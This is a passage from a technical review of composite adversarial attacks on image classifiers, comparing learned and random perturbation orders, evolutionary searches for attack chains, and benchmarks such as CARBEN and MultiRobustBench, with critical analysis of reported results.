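Almost half of the weight therefore belongs to chains that use one perturbation twice and omit the other. The problem grows with the number of perturbations. Six perturbations can form 6⁶ = 46,656 sequences, of which only 720 use each perturbation once. If the perturbations have equal weights at every position, these valid orders have about 1.5% of the weight. Blends of hue and saturation changes also contain repeated perturbations, although they cannot be separated as neatly into chains because the changes are not linear.

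Blending also creates images that no chain would produce. A hue shift of 180 degrees turns pure red into cyan, and an even blend of the two is grey, which has no hue. Blending an image with its rotated copy adds a faint second copy of every edge. The gradient at such an image may be of little use for predicting the loss on a real chain.

Another difficulty is that the surrogate uses parameters, such as the noise, that Comp-PGD computed for the previous order. If the attack moved the noise to another position, Comp-PGD would recompute it and might find much more effective noise. The gradient of Z cannot account for this, although refitting the noise may be the main benefit of changing the order.

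Hsiung and colleagues note that the set of doubly stochastic matrices is convex, which makes it easy to keep Z within the set. The search may still miss the best order, because the loss can have many separate peaks, so the quality of the learned orders has to be tested experimentally.

### Learned against random orders

In Hsiung and colleagues' results, learned orders raised the attack success rate over random orders by an average of 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet. These averages cover all models and attacks with and without noise. The table gives success rates in percent for some of the models, including two for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

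| Dataset and model | Five semantic, random | Five semantic, learned | All six, random | All six, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 37.4 | 53.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity-trained | 63.8 | 75.5 | 87.6 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10, GAT-f | 15.2 | 19.8 | 63.5 | 77.1 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 59.1 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity-trained | 77.6 | 85.6 | 88.7 | 95.5 |
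| ImageNet, GAT-f | 27.8 | 34.6 | 69.1 | 80.3 |
| SVHN, TRADES | 47.6 | 61.6 | 75.0 | 88.2 |
| SVHN, GAT-f | 8.5 | 11.4 | 60.3 | 71.3 |

The averages slightly understate the gain because they include ordinary models under all six perturbations, where random orders already succeed every time. Without those cases, the gains are about 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet. Hsiung and colleagues also used t-tests to compare ten runs. For the L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 model, the reported spread between runs is at most 0.3 points, too small to explain gaps of 8 to 12 points.

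It is less certain that better orders explain the gains from learning the order. CAA has up to five rounds to learn an order, and with early stopping each round is also another attempt with new parameters. Tsai and colleagues describe these rounds only for learned orders, which suggests that their random-order attacks had a single attempt. The later algorithm reshuffles the random order in each round, but Hsiung and colleagues do not state how many rounds the random-order attacks had in their experiments.

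Extra attempts alone could raise the success rate substantially. Suppose a single random order fools the L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 model on 63.8% of images, and each further attempt succeeds on 8% of those that remain. After four more attempts, the success rate would be 74.1%, close to the 75.5% for the learned order. If the random-order attacks already had five rounds, this objection does not apply.

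The results without noise give some reason to take the objection seriously. The order of the five semantic perturbations makes little difference to the images they can produce, apart from the effects of clipping and of whether brightness or contrast comes first. Yet on CIFAR-10, learning the order gained about 10 points on average without noise and 8 with it. Placing noise late cannot explain the gain without noise. Clipping and the sequence in which Comp-PGD fixes the parameters may explain part of it, but so could a larger number of attempts.

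Tsai and colleagues also found that learning the order did not always help. Against an L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 model, attacks combining hue, saturation and noise succeeded on 40.1% of images with the learned order and 40.2% with random orders. Against a TRADES model, the figures were 42.3% and 42.7%. These near-equal results fit neither explanation well, since the extra attempts should have helped even if the order did not. When rotation replaced saturation, learning the order gained 14.2 points against the TRADES model.

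No published experiment appears to compare the learned order with the best of all possible orders. Hsiung and colleagues tested grid search with only one order because the number of orders grows so quickly with the number of perturbations. For the *CARBEN* demonstration, they generated sample images for every combination and order, but they report no success rates for them.

With six perturbations, a full search over orders would take 43,200 Comp-PGD updates per image (720 orders at 60 updates each), compared with 300 for five rounds of CAA. With three, it would take only 180 (six orders at 30 updates each), compared with 150 for five rounds of CAA. A full search over three perturbations would therefore take only slightly more updates than learning the order, and would show how often CAA misses the best one.

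For longer chains, a fair comparison would give random orders the same five rounds as learned ones. It should also include a fixed rule that always puts noise last, because a random order of six perturbations puts it last only one time in six. If that rule worked as well as the learned orders, an attacker could skip the scheduling matrix.

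## Searching for which perturbations to chain and how often

CAA starts from a fixed list of perturbations and learns only their order, so each one appears exactly once. An attacker might do better by leaving some out or using one twice. That makes the search much larger, because five perturbations have 120 orders but form 390,625 chains of length eight if each may appear any number of times. Most searches over such chains use genetic algorithms, which need only a score for each chain, not a gradient with respect to its contents.

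Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, built chains of three or five changes to colour and sharpness, each at a fixed strength, and allowed repeats. They searched for the single chain that lowers accuracy most across a whole dataset. On CIFAR-10, the worst chain from random search lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 72.4%, and the worst from a genetic algorithm lowered it to 56.5%, though the genetic algorithm had about three times as many trials. On MNIST, the genetic algorithm lowered accuracy to 12.2% in 6,000 trials, while random search reached 16.0% in 10,000.

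### How NSGA-II works

Volpi and Murino scored each chain by accuracy alone. An attacker may also care about computing time or how altered the image looks. NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that Deb and colleagues published in 2002, can optimize two such goals without merging them into one number. It searches for the Pareto front, which consists of the chains that no other chain dominates. One chain dominates another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one.

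The table shows an invented population of five chains, each with three places. A dash marks an empty place, and lower scores are better in both score columns.

| Chain | Accuracy left | Cost in steps | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, rotation, noise | 30% | 90 | 1 |
| –, fog, noise | 45% | 60 | 1 |
| –, –, fog | 75% | 10 | 1 |
| Rotation, –, noise | 50% | 80 | 2 |
| Rotation, rotation, noise | 55% | 110 | 3 |

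The top three chains form the Pareto front. "Rotation, –, noise" has rank 2 because fog and noise do more damage at a lower cost. NSGA-II then produces the next population:

1. Crossover cuts two chains at the same place and swaps their ends. Cutting "–, fog, noise" and "rotation, –, noise" after the first place gives "–, –, noise" and "rotation, fog, noise".
2. Mutation changes a place at random, for example turning "–, –, noise" into "fog, –, noise".
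3. The algorithm scores the new chains and ranks them together with the old ones.
4. It fills the next population from the best rank down. If a rank has more chains than there are places left, it keeps those whose scores lie furthest from their neighbours', so that the population stays spread along the front.

*Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach* (Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni, 2021) used this ranking to find chains of Instagram-style photo filters that fool a classifier and evade a detector. One chain, applied with the same filter strengths to every image, fooled a CIFAR-10 network on about 64% of 9,800 images not used in the search.

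### Mao et al.'s attack search

*Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2021) uses NSGA-II to chain ready-made attack algorithms. Its method is also abbreviated to CAA but is different from Hsiung and colleagues' attack. The pool has 32 elements: six L-infinity attacks, six L2 attacks, 19 "unrestricted" attacks with no overall norm limit, and an identity element that returns the image unchanged. Each attack starts from the image that the previous one produced. The chain has a fixed number of places, so the search shortens it by putting the identity element in one of them.

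For L-infinity and L2 attacks, the search also chooses a strength and a number of steps from eight values each. With six L-infinity attacks and the identity element, a chain of three has (7 × 8 × 8)³, or about 90 million, variants. The search minimises

−(number of errors) + α · (total number of steps)

where α sets the price of computation.

In a longer version of the paper, Mao and colleagues (2020) report that they ran NSGA-II with a population of 20 for 40 generations, with ten new chains in each, or about 420 chains in all. The search took three GPU-days and found a chain that left an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with 49.18% accuracy. The best of 100 random chains left it with 52.09%, making it weaker than the best single attack in the pool, which left it with 50.12%. But the random search ran for only eight hours, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of NSGA-II.

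### Chains that stay within one norm ball

Mao and colleagues search the L-infinity, L2 and unrestricted pools separately, so most of their results do not mix perturbation types. A typical L-infinity chain runs one PGD variant for 50 steps, the same variant for 25 and another for 125, all with a budget of 8/255. Between attacks, the method clips or rescales the total perturbation to keep it within the budget. The final image therefore lies in the same ball that ordinary PGD searches, and an ideal single attack could find it too. Chaining only improves the search, for instance when one algorithm brings the image close to being misclassified and another, with a different loss function, causes the misclassification.

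Mao and colleagues tested 11 defences and compared their search with AutoAttack on nine of them. The chains they found for each defence lowered accuracy by 0.06 to 0.87 points more than AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and by 0.2 to 2.3 points more on ImageNet. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) later described the improvement as up to 1%, which fits CIFAR-10 but understates the ImageNet results. The ImageNet gains deserve some caution, because Mao and colleagues describe using 1,000 test images, and a single pass over these would give accuracies in multiples of 0.1%, not figures such as 19.27%.

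These comparisons are dated, since the nine defences are from 2017 to 2019. The saving in computation was larger than the gain in strength. The chain used 800 gradient evaluations per image, compared with 4,850 for AutoAttack. The 800 covers one pass through the chain above, in which the first two attacks each try nine target classes (9 × 50 + 9 × 25 + 125). The conference paper also describes running every shortened version of the chain and keeping any success, which would take more evaluations.

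Yao and colleagues built a search that also covers loss functions and changes to the defended network. Its sequences run each attack independently and keep the first success, rather than passing images from one attack to the next. The search found 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences, but it changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points on five leading adversarially trained models. Recombining known algorithms within one norm ball seems to help little against such models.

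### Chains that mix perturbation types

Mao and colleagues introduce their idea by combining a spatial attack with FGSM, which adds L-infinity noise in a single gradient step. The stronger attack alone lowers the model's accuracy from 90% to 65%, and choosing the more effective attack for each image lowers it to 56%. Running FGSM on the output of the spatial attack lowers it to 30%. This is 26 percentage points below the 56% from choosing between the attacks, a difference the paper calls a "26% higher error rate".

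The combined loss of 60 points is super-additive, because neither attack alone causes a loss of more than 25. But Mao and colleagues don't name the model or the budgets, so it is hard to know how far the result applies. Their search could not have found this chain, because FGSM is only in the L-infinity pool and the spatial attack is only in the unrestricted pool.

The unrestricted search mixes perturbation types. Its pool contains 17 image corruptions, such as fog and blur, at the lowest severity. It also includes a spatial attack with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 5 pixels, and SPSA, a noise attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. The noise budget is 16/255. The search selects only the attacks and their order, with no penalty for computation.

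Mao and colleagues ran the search against two models that distinguish birds from bicycles. When the corruptions, the spatial attack and SPSA were applied separately, one model kept 100% accuracy and the other at least 99.5%. The chains found by the search reduced their accuracy to 7.9% and 4.0%, respectively. A union adversary with the same attacks would have caused no errors in the first model, so all of that model's errors required a chain.

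Some of the damage may come from repeating one perturbation type rather than mixing several. One chain that the search found applies fog twice at the same strength and then SPSA, so the image ends up foggier than the single-attack test allowed. Mao and colleagues do not report accuracy for each chain, and they rely on sample images to show that the label still applies. All five chains they illustrate end with SPSA, which agrees with Hsiung and colleagues' finding that noise works best last.

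### Repeating a perturbation within its budget

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations*, allow repeats but divide a perturbation's range among its appearances. Their method, MES-VCSP, uses Hsiung and colleagues' five semantic perturbations, without noise, in chains of up to eight. If a chain contains two rotations, each may turn the image by up to 5 degrees, so the total stays within 10. Dividing the range is less exact for saturation because its factors multiply. Halving the range gives factors from 0.85 to 1.15, and applying 1.15 twice gives about 1.32, slightly over the original limit of 1.3.

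MES-VCSP uses NSGA-II to minimise both robust accuracy and the L2 distance from the original image. Sun and colleagues treat a small L2 distance as a sign of a natural-looking image, which is doubtful for rotations and colour changes. After each generation, a local search takes one chain from the Pareto front, tries replacing each of its perturbations in turn, and then adds a random one to the end.

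Sun and colleagues searched on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, VGG19, and found this chain: rotation, saturation, hue, saturation, contrast, rotation, brightness. They then used it on four other networks. The table gives attack success rates in percent for this seven-step chain and for the five perturbations used once each. The learned orders come from Hsiung and colleagues' scheduling method.

| Model | Five, fixed order | Seven, fixed order | Five, learned order | Seven, learned order |
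|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 53.4 | 67.7 | 77.7 | 85.2 |
| ResNet18 | 45.6 | 64.6 | 70.9 | 83.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 44.5 | 66.3 | 70.9 | 84.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 73.5 | 83.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 53.0 | 70.9 | 79.4 | 88.7 |

The longer chain did better on every model, and the gains carried over to networks not used in the search. Learning the order of five perturbations helped even more than lengthening the chain, but took 7.5 to 11 times as long as using a fixed order, so some of the benefit may come from extra attempts. Against CIFAR-10 models trained with GAT, the longer chain's advantage shrank to between 5 and 10 points.

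An experiment on ImageNet varied both chain length and search method. Against one adversarially trained model, local search succeeded 32.1% of the time when each perturbation appeared once, and 55.0% when the chain had eight places and allowed repeats. Random search succeeded 25.8% and 43.6% of the time, so the longer chain raised the success rate more than the better search did. The chain of eight listed for random search is identical to the one listed for MES-VCSP in the main ImageNet results. There are 390,625 possible chains of that length, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and one of the two may be mislabelled.

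Sun and colleagues attribute the benefit of repeating a perturbation to a better search, not to a wider range of possible images. Each repeat starts from a new random value, which gives the attack another chance to escape a poor solution. They tested this with rotation, since two turns of up to 5 degrees cover the same angles as one of up to 10. Against a defended CIFAR-10 model, one rotation succeeded on 8.3% of images, two on 8.7% and three on 9.7%. The gains are small, and some may come from the interpolation blur that each extra rotation adds.

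Another possible explanation is that the searches are very short. MES-VCSP makes one gradient update per perturbation, while the five-perturbation attack in these tests makes two. If Sun and colleagues kept Hsiung and colleagues' step-size rule, a single update would be larger than the perturbation's whole range, so every perturbation would end at one of its limits. One rotation would always be 10 degrees in either direction, but two could also cancel out, giving the attack more options. Hsiung and colleagues normally make ten updates per perturbation, which already allows many intermediate angles, so repeating a perturbation might add much less to their full-strength attack.

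### TESTNAV: damage against fidelity

In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) search for combinations of perturbations that greatly reduce a model's accuracy while leaving the input close to the original. *TestifAI* (2026), an earlier framework from the same group, argues that nobody can anticipate all the combinations by hand, and estimates the effects of larger combinations from tests of smaller ones.

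TESTNAV uses four perturbation types, each at a level from 0 (absent) to 5. This gives 6⁴ = 1,296 configurations, such as (1, 5, 1, 1), with the types always in the same order. TESTNAV applies the same levels to every input in the test set and does not optimise for individual inputs, so it is a stress test rather than an attack. An attacker who could choose the worst configuration for each image would do at least as much damage.

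| Model | Test set | Perturbations | Clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-S36 | 10,000 Tiny ImageNet photographs | Speckle noise, glass blur, brightness, pixelation | 86.7% |
| RoBERTa | 1,000 pairs of questions that may mean the same | Synonyms, typos, contractions, punctuation | 91.2% |
| CodeGen-2B | 164 HumanEval programming problems | Typos, letter case, spaces, line breaks | 23.2% |
| CodeGen-2B | 974 MBPP programming problems | Typos, letter case, spaces, line breaks | 31.9% |

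Arif and colleagues use two measures of fidelity for each test set. For images, SSIM compares each altered picture with its original, and KID compares the altered set as a whole with the original set. For text and code, chrF compares short sequences of characters, and BERT-F1 compares a language model's representations. NSGA-II keeps a population of 110 configurations, mixes and shifts their levels, rounds the results to whole numbers and ranks them by fidelity and lost performance.

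Arif and colleagues also evaluated all 1,296 configurations on each test set, so they knew the true Pareto fronts. TESTNAV found complete fronts up to 2.15 times sooner than the other searches that also found them. It had to evaluate between 35.8% and 89.3% of the configurations to do so.

TESTNAV found the front earliest in three of eight settings, both of the image settings and one of the code settings. In the other five, a greedy search or an ordinary genetic algorithm was faster. Arif and colleagues had also tuned TESTNAV on these test sets using the known fronts, which someone testing a new model would not have.

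They conclude that the search needs to target both lost performance and fidelity, but their results only partly support this. Searching for lost performance alone scored at most 0.384, worse than random search, which gets about 0.5. Searching for fidelity alone scored up to 0.771, higher than TESTNAV's best score of 0.730, so it must have beaten TESTNAV in at least one setting.

Arif and colleagues also report that fidelity does not fall steadily as the number of perturbations grows, partly because four perturbations at severity level 1 can alter an image less than one at level 5. The Pareto fronts are more informative, because a combination is on the front only if no single perturbation, at any level, does at least as well on both damage and fidelity and better on one. For images, 18 of the 27 configurations on the SSIM front combine at least two types. Jordan and colleagues' results for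 flow and noise were consistent with this. However, the mix of single and combined perturbations depends heavily on the fidelity measure. The SSIM front has nine single perturbations and four combinations of three, while the KID front has four single perturbations and 14 combinations of three.

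## What composite attacks do to models trained against one type

Hsiung and colleagues designed CAA partly to test classifiers that already had a defence. They ran it on ordinary classifiers and on top-ranked models from RobustBench, most of which were trained against L-infinity noise. On CIFAR-10, the chain of six perturbations left all of these models with less than 4% accuracy.

The table gives accuracy in percent, and all the chains use learned orders. ResNet50 and WideResNet34 are network designs. FAT and AWP are variants of L-infinity training. FAT uses milder adversarial examples, and AWP also perturbs the model's weights during training.

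| Model | Clean | Noise | Hue, saturation, noise | Brightness, contrast, noise | Five semantic | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary | 95.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50, L-infinity | 87.0 | 53.5 | 30.8 | 19.1 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| ResNet50, perceptual (own responses) | 82.4 | 41.2 | 20.9 | 17.9 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| ResNet50, perceptual (AlexNet) | 71.6 | 41.9 | 20.7 | 16.5 | 12.2 | 2.5 |
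| WideResNet34, ordinary | 94.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29.9 | 0.0 |
| WideResNet34, TRADES | 84.9 | 55.8 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| WideResNet34, FAT | 88.1 | 54.7 | 29.8 | 12.8 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| WideResNet34, AWP | 85.4 | 59.4 | 34.2 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 1.7 |

Neither of the two perceptually trained models did better than the L-infinity-trained ResNet50 on any of the chains, although perceptual training might seem the best candidate for resisting many perturbation types at once. It trains on the most damaging images within a small LPIPS distance of the original, whatever kind of change produces them. One model measures this distance with its own internal responses, and the other uses those of a separate network, AlexNet. They probably did no better because a large hue shift or a 10-degree rotation takes an image well outside the LPIPS distance used in training.

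On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues started with hue and added the other perturbations one at a time, so each column in the next table includes the perturbations from the previous column. Fast-AT is a quick version of L-infinity training.

| Model | Clean | Hue | + saturation | + rotation and brightness | + contrast | + noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 50.9 | 45.8 | 25.8 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
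| L-infinity | 62.4 | 38.1 | 33.9 | 14.4 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| Fast-AT | 53.8 | 27.8 | 23.9 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 1.0 |

Training against a spatial perturbation alone fails in much the same way. Jordan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against StAdv, and it kept 23.9% accuracy under StAdv, 0.4% under noise and 0.1% under both. They trained another network on FGSM, the single-step noise attack, and it scored 95.0% under FGSM, higher than its clean accuracy of 90.1%, but 0.5% under PGD noise. It had evidently learned to recognise the output of one algorithm, so a composite attack had little robustness to remove.

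### Why noise training can hurt against colour changes

When the chain contains no noise, L-infinity training can make a model less accurate than ordinary training does. Under the five semantic perturbations, the L-infinity-trained ResNet50 kept 21.3% accuracy, compared with 44.2% for the ordinary model. On SVHN, the TRADES-trained model scored 34.7% and the ordinary model 68.7%.

Lower clean accuracy accounts for only a small part of this on CIFAR-10, where the two ResNet50 models start 8.2 points apart and end 22.9 apart. The table shows where the rest comes from by listing how many percentage points of accuracy each perturbation removes on its own.

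| CIFAR-10 model | Hue | Saturation | Rotation | Brightness | Contrast | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary | 13.4 | 1.2 | 7.1 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 26.3 |
| ResNet50, L-infinity | 16.2 | 2.2 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 43.0 |
| WideResNet34, ordinary | 18.2 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 2.7 | 34.1 |
| WideResNet34, TRADES | 19.2 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 15.2 | 14.2 | 58.2 |

Rotation and saturation changes do about as much damage to noise-trained models as to models without noise training. Hue changes do only slightly more damage to the noise-trained models, while brightness and contrast changes do three to five times as much.

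The noise budget may explain how contrast changes affect a model trained against noise. Noise of 8/255 can darken one region and lighten the next, erasing any difference of up to 16/255 between them, so a model that withstands such noise has to ignore differences that small. If two regions differ by 20/255, the noise cannot hide the boundary, but a contrast factor of 0.7 shrinks the difference to 14/255. An ordinary model can still use that difference, while the noise-trained model has learned to ignore it.

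This doesn't explain the effect of brightness changes, which shift both regions equally. Noise-trained models cannot rely on fine texture, so they may depend more on broad patches of light and dark, which a brightness change alters directly. They may also score the correct class above the others by a smaller margin before any attack. Hsiung and colleagues do not test any of these explanations.

The ImageNet results are weaker evidence of harm. Under the semantic chain with learned orders, the L-infinity-trained model was 11.6 points less accurate than the ordinary one (9.0% against 20.6%), but it was already 13.7 points less accurate before the attack. It lost a larger share of the images it had classified correctly than the ordinary model did, but slightly fewer images in total.

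### More damage than the separate attacks explain

A chain could do more damage than any single perturbation simply because each one fools the model on different images. The single-attack figures make it possible to test this. For the L-infinity-trained ResNet50, the five separate losses add up to 43.0 points. Even if no image fell to two of the attacks, a union adversary choosing among them would leave 87.0 − 43.0 = 44.0% accuracy. Any overlap would leave more. If the failures were independent, the share left would be

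87.0 × (70.8/87.0) × (84.8/87.0) × (79.5/87.0) × (77.0/87.0) × (79.9/87.0) ≈ 51.3%

The chain leaves 21.3%. At least 22.7% of the test images therefore withstood each of the five attacks but fell to the combination.

The same calculation gives mixed results for other models. "No overlap" is the lowest accuracy that a union of the five single attacks could leave.

| Dataset and model | No overlap | Independent failures | Chain, random order | Chain, learned order |
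|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet50 | 68.9 | 71.2 | 59.7 | 44.2 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity ResNet50 | 44.0 | 51.3 | 31.5 | 21.3 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 26.7 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 8.1 |
| SVHN, TRADES | 57.2 | 61.3 | 47.3 | 34.7 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 28.2 | 37.3 | 31.2 | 20.6 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 7.4 | 22.4 | 14.0 | 9.0 |

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the chain lowers accuracy below the no-overlap figure even in random order, so the effect doesn't depend on learning the order. On ImageNet, the L-infinity-trained model keeps 9.0% accuracy, slightly more than the 7.4% it would keep if each attack fooled it on different images. Such a complete lack of overlap is unlikely, because an image that the model barely gets right will tend to fall to several attacks. The perturbations probably combine on ImageNet too, but these figures don't prove it.

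The single attacks may have been searched less thoroughly than CAA, which would weaken the calculation. Hsiung and colleagues do not state whether the single attacks had as many rounds. Hue is the most doubtful case because its steps were coarse. Still, the five losses would have to total at least 65.7 points, about one and a half times the reported 43.0, for separate failures to account for the whole drop on the L-infinity-trained ResNet50. An exhaustive check would take little compute, since each semantic perturbation has only one parameter and a hundred evenly spaced values would cover its range well.

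### Is it only a larger budget?

One objection is that CAA allows a larger total change to the input, because the attacker gets six full perturbation budgets instead of one. Doubling the noise allowed in a single attack would also lower accuracy.

We can't answer this from the calculation above, because attacks that fail alone can succeed together even if their effects only add up. Suppose the correct class leads by 3.0, and hue, brightness and contrast can lower the lead by 1.4, 1.0 and 1.0. No single attack succeeds, but together they lower the lead by 3.4, which is enough. A linear classifier could behave this way, as in the earlier example with two full noise budgets. The images misclassified only under the chained attack show that testing each type separately misses many errors, but not that five types are worse than one type with a bigger budget.

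A shared budget would help separate the two. With an even five-way split, the attacker could turn the hue by up to 36 degrees and the image by 2 degrees, shift the brightness by 0.04, and scale contrast and saturation by factors from 0.94 to 1.06. An affine adversary could also choose an uneven split for each image. If this attacker still beat the union, mixing would be the cause. Hsiung and colleagues report no such test.

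Another approach is to measure how much the finished image has changed, regardless of the attack's limits. When Jordan and colleagues varied the limits on flow and noise, they measured this change with LPIPS and with SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches. Adding full noise to full-strength StAdv more than halved the model's accuracy, yet the resulting images were closer to the originals than those from StAdv alone. On an SSIM scale where identical images score 0, the combined attack scored 2.75 and StAdv alone scored 3.63. The LPIPS distance was also smaller for the combined attack. Adding noise of just 2/255 to full-strength StAdv lowered the LPIPS distance from 5.00 to 3.45 and accuracy by about two points.

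A larger allowance does not necessarily mean a larger visible change. Jordan and colleagues also varied both limits over a grid and found that, among settings that left the model equally accurate, a mixture always gave the lowest LPIPS distance. The full combination did distort the images more than noise alone, 2.75 against 1.79 under SSIM, so part of its extra strength comes with more visible distortion.

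The worry that an attack merely exploits flaws in LPIPS is greatest for the experiment in which the attacker minimised LPIPS directly. But adding flow to the noise also reduced the distance under SSIM, which that attack did not target, from 0.038 to 0.025. This lessens the worry but doesn't remove it, since both measures only approximate human perception.

Their theorem about images that only the combination can reach applies to almost any photograph. With noise of 8 brightness levels and flow of up to one pixel, it requires only one pixel that differs from all its neighbours by less than 4 levels and another that differs from a pixel directly beside it by more than 8. The theorem does not show whether a classifier would misclassify the images reached.

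### Does the label survive?

For a defender, the total budget matters less than whether people would still give the image the same label. Jordan and colleagues assume that if people tolerate small amounts of noise and small movements separately, they probably tolerate both together. This assumption is plausible for half-pixel displacements and faint noise, but CAA's ranges are much wider.

Hue is the most questionable perturbation because some ImageNet classes depend on colour. A Granny Smith apple is green by definition, and colour is one of the main differences between a lemon and an orange. For the CIFAR-10 classes, a full turn of the colour wheel is harmless. Hue changes alone lowered the ordinary ResNet50's accuracy by 25.2 points on ImageNet and 13.4 on CIFAR-10. Even GAT-f, which trains on hue changes, lost 9.0 points on ImageNet and 1.1 on CIFAR-10. Some of the ImageNet errors may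 therefore be images that the original label no longer fits.

The printed formula for hue clips the shifted value at the end of the scale, so a shift of 180 degrees would turn cyan, blue and magenta into the same red. This could do more harm than rotating the hues around the colour wheel, which would keep them distinct. The code may well rotate them instead.

Models trained against noise remain vulnerable when the composite attack leaves out hue. Separate brightness, contrast and noise attacks lower the L-infinity-trained ResNet50's accuracy by 10.0, 7.1 and 33.5 points, so the model would classify at least 36.4% of images correctly under all three attacks applied one at a time. Chaining the three lowered accuracy to 19.1%. Using AutoAttack's stronger result for noise reduces the 36.4% bound only to 32.1%.

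But even these milder changes can erase an object when they act together. Take a pale aeroplane with a pixel value of 0.9 against a sky of 0.7:

| Change | Aeroplane | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Brightness + 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Contrast × 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Brightness, then contrast | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each change alone leaves the aeroplane visible, but the two together turn the picture white. This extreme is probably rare, because real photographs have shadows and texture that would usually survive. Still, limits that keep an image recognisable under each type of change separately do not guarantee that it stays recognisable under both, and 100% accuracy under CAA may be impossible for people as well.

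Hsiung and colleagues offer only sample images as evidence, which can't show how often this happens. Xiao and colleagues tested 93 people, but only on StAdv. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, ran a small experiment that could easily be adapted to composite attacks. They laid geometric masks over photographs from ten ImageNet classes and asked six people to choose the class, using 25 images at each of four opacities. The participants averaged more than 93% accuracy at every opacity. If people did as well on CAA's worst images, the label objection would be much weaker, but if they scored 70%, a model's 21.3% would seem less bad.

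### CARBEN and the ranking of models

The demonstration that lets visitors rearrange a chain is part of CARBEN (Composite Adversarial Robustness Benchmark). Hsiung and colleagues also set up a leaderboard, with a notebook that guides users through running CAA on their own CIFAR-10 models. The attacker knows everything about the model. Each entry lists clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, under the five semantic perturbations, and under all six perturbations. The leaderboard ranks models by their accuracy under all six.

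In the 2022 rankings, GAT came first on both datasets, under the kind of attack it had trained on. Two L-infinity-trained models that also learned from computer-generated images came second and third on CIFAR-10. The third-placed model was more accurate than the second under AutoAttack (66.1% against 56.9%), but less accurate under the semantic chain (17.4% against 22.2%) and the full chain (4.9% against 6.6%). On ImageNet, the third-placed model led the second by 9.2 points under AutoAttack but trailed it by 1.9 points under the full chain.

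Hsiung and colleagues argue that robustness rankings based on noise alone are biased. They took the top ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and compared their rankings under AutoAttack and CAA using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation was 0.36 when CAA applied its perturbations in random order and 0.38 when it used a learned order.

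Ten models are too few to conclude much from this. A correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to differ significantly from zero. The 95% interval around 0.38 runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with either no relation or a fairly strong one. Taking only the top ten also tends to lower the correlation, because their scores under AutoAttack are close together. Under the full chain, most noise-trained models have only a few percent accuracy left, so a few tenths of a point can change their order.

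A third figure, 0.16, has two conflicting descriptions. The CAA paper presents it as the correlation between random and learned orders, which would mean that CAA's results under the two are only weakly related. The CARBEN paper presents it as the correlation between AutoAttack and the semantic chain. The second description is more likely to be right, because the six defended CIFAR-10 models in the first table above rank identically under random and learned semantic chains.

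Among those six models, the correlation between accuracy under AutoAttack and accuracy under the learned semantic chain is −0.77. The network design could be responsible, because the three models that do best under AutoAttack are all WideResNets and the other three are all ResNet50s. The accuracies themselves are better evidence than any of these correlations. One model has 59.4% accuracy under noise but 1.7% under the full chain, so the first number is a poor guide to the second.

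Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection to CARBEN in *MultiRobustBench*. Its colour changes and rotations act on the whole image and are weaker than StAdv or ReColorAdv, so a good score may not reflect robustness to multiple attacks in general. The single-attack results support this. Rotation alone left the L-infinity-trained ResNet50 with 79.5% accuracy, while StAdv left Jordan and colleagues' noise-trained network with 14.0%. CAA is still a severe test for noise-trained models, but a model could do well on it and still be vulnerable to finer spatial changes.

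MultiRobustBench tests 16 defended models against nine attack types, including StAdv, ReColorAdv and image-compression artefacts, at 20 strengths each, but it runs each attack separately. Its main score divides a model's accuracy under an attack by the best accuracy of any model under that attack, so a model with 40% accuracy scores 80 if the best model reaches 50%. Dai and colleagues found that the models did reasonably well on average, but in the worst case every model did worse than random guessing. An attacker who can combine the nine types can also use just one of them, so an ideal composite attack would do at least as much damage as the worst single attack.

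### Newer classifiers

The CAA results come from convolutional networks of moderate size. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and compare them. Some newer classifiers, such as CLIP, learn from pairs of images and captions. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models, including CLIP, SigLIP 2 and DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images. The tests included random changes to hue, saturation, contrast and brightness, made one at a time, as well as masks, image corruptions and artistic renderings.

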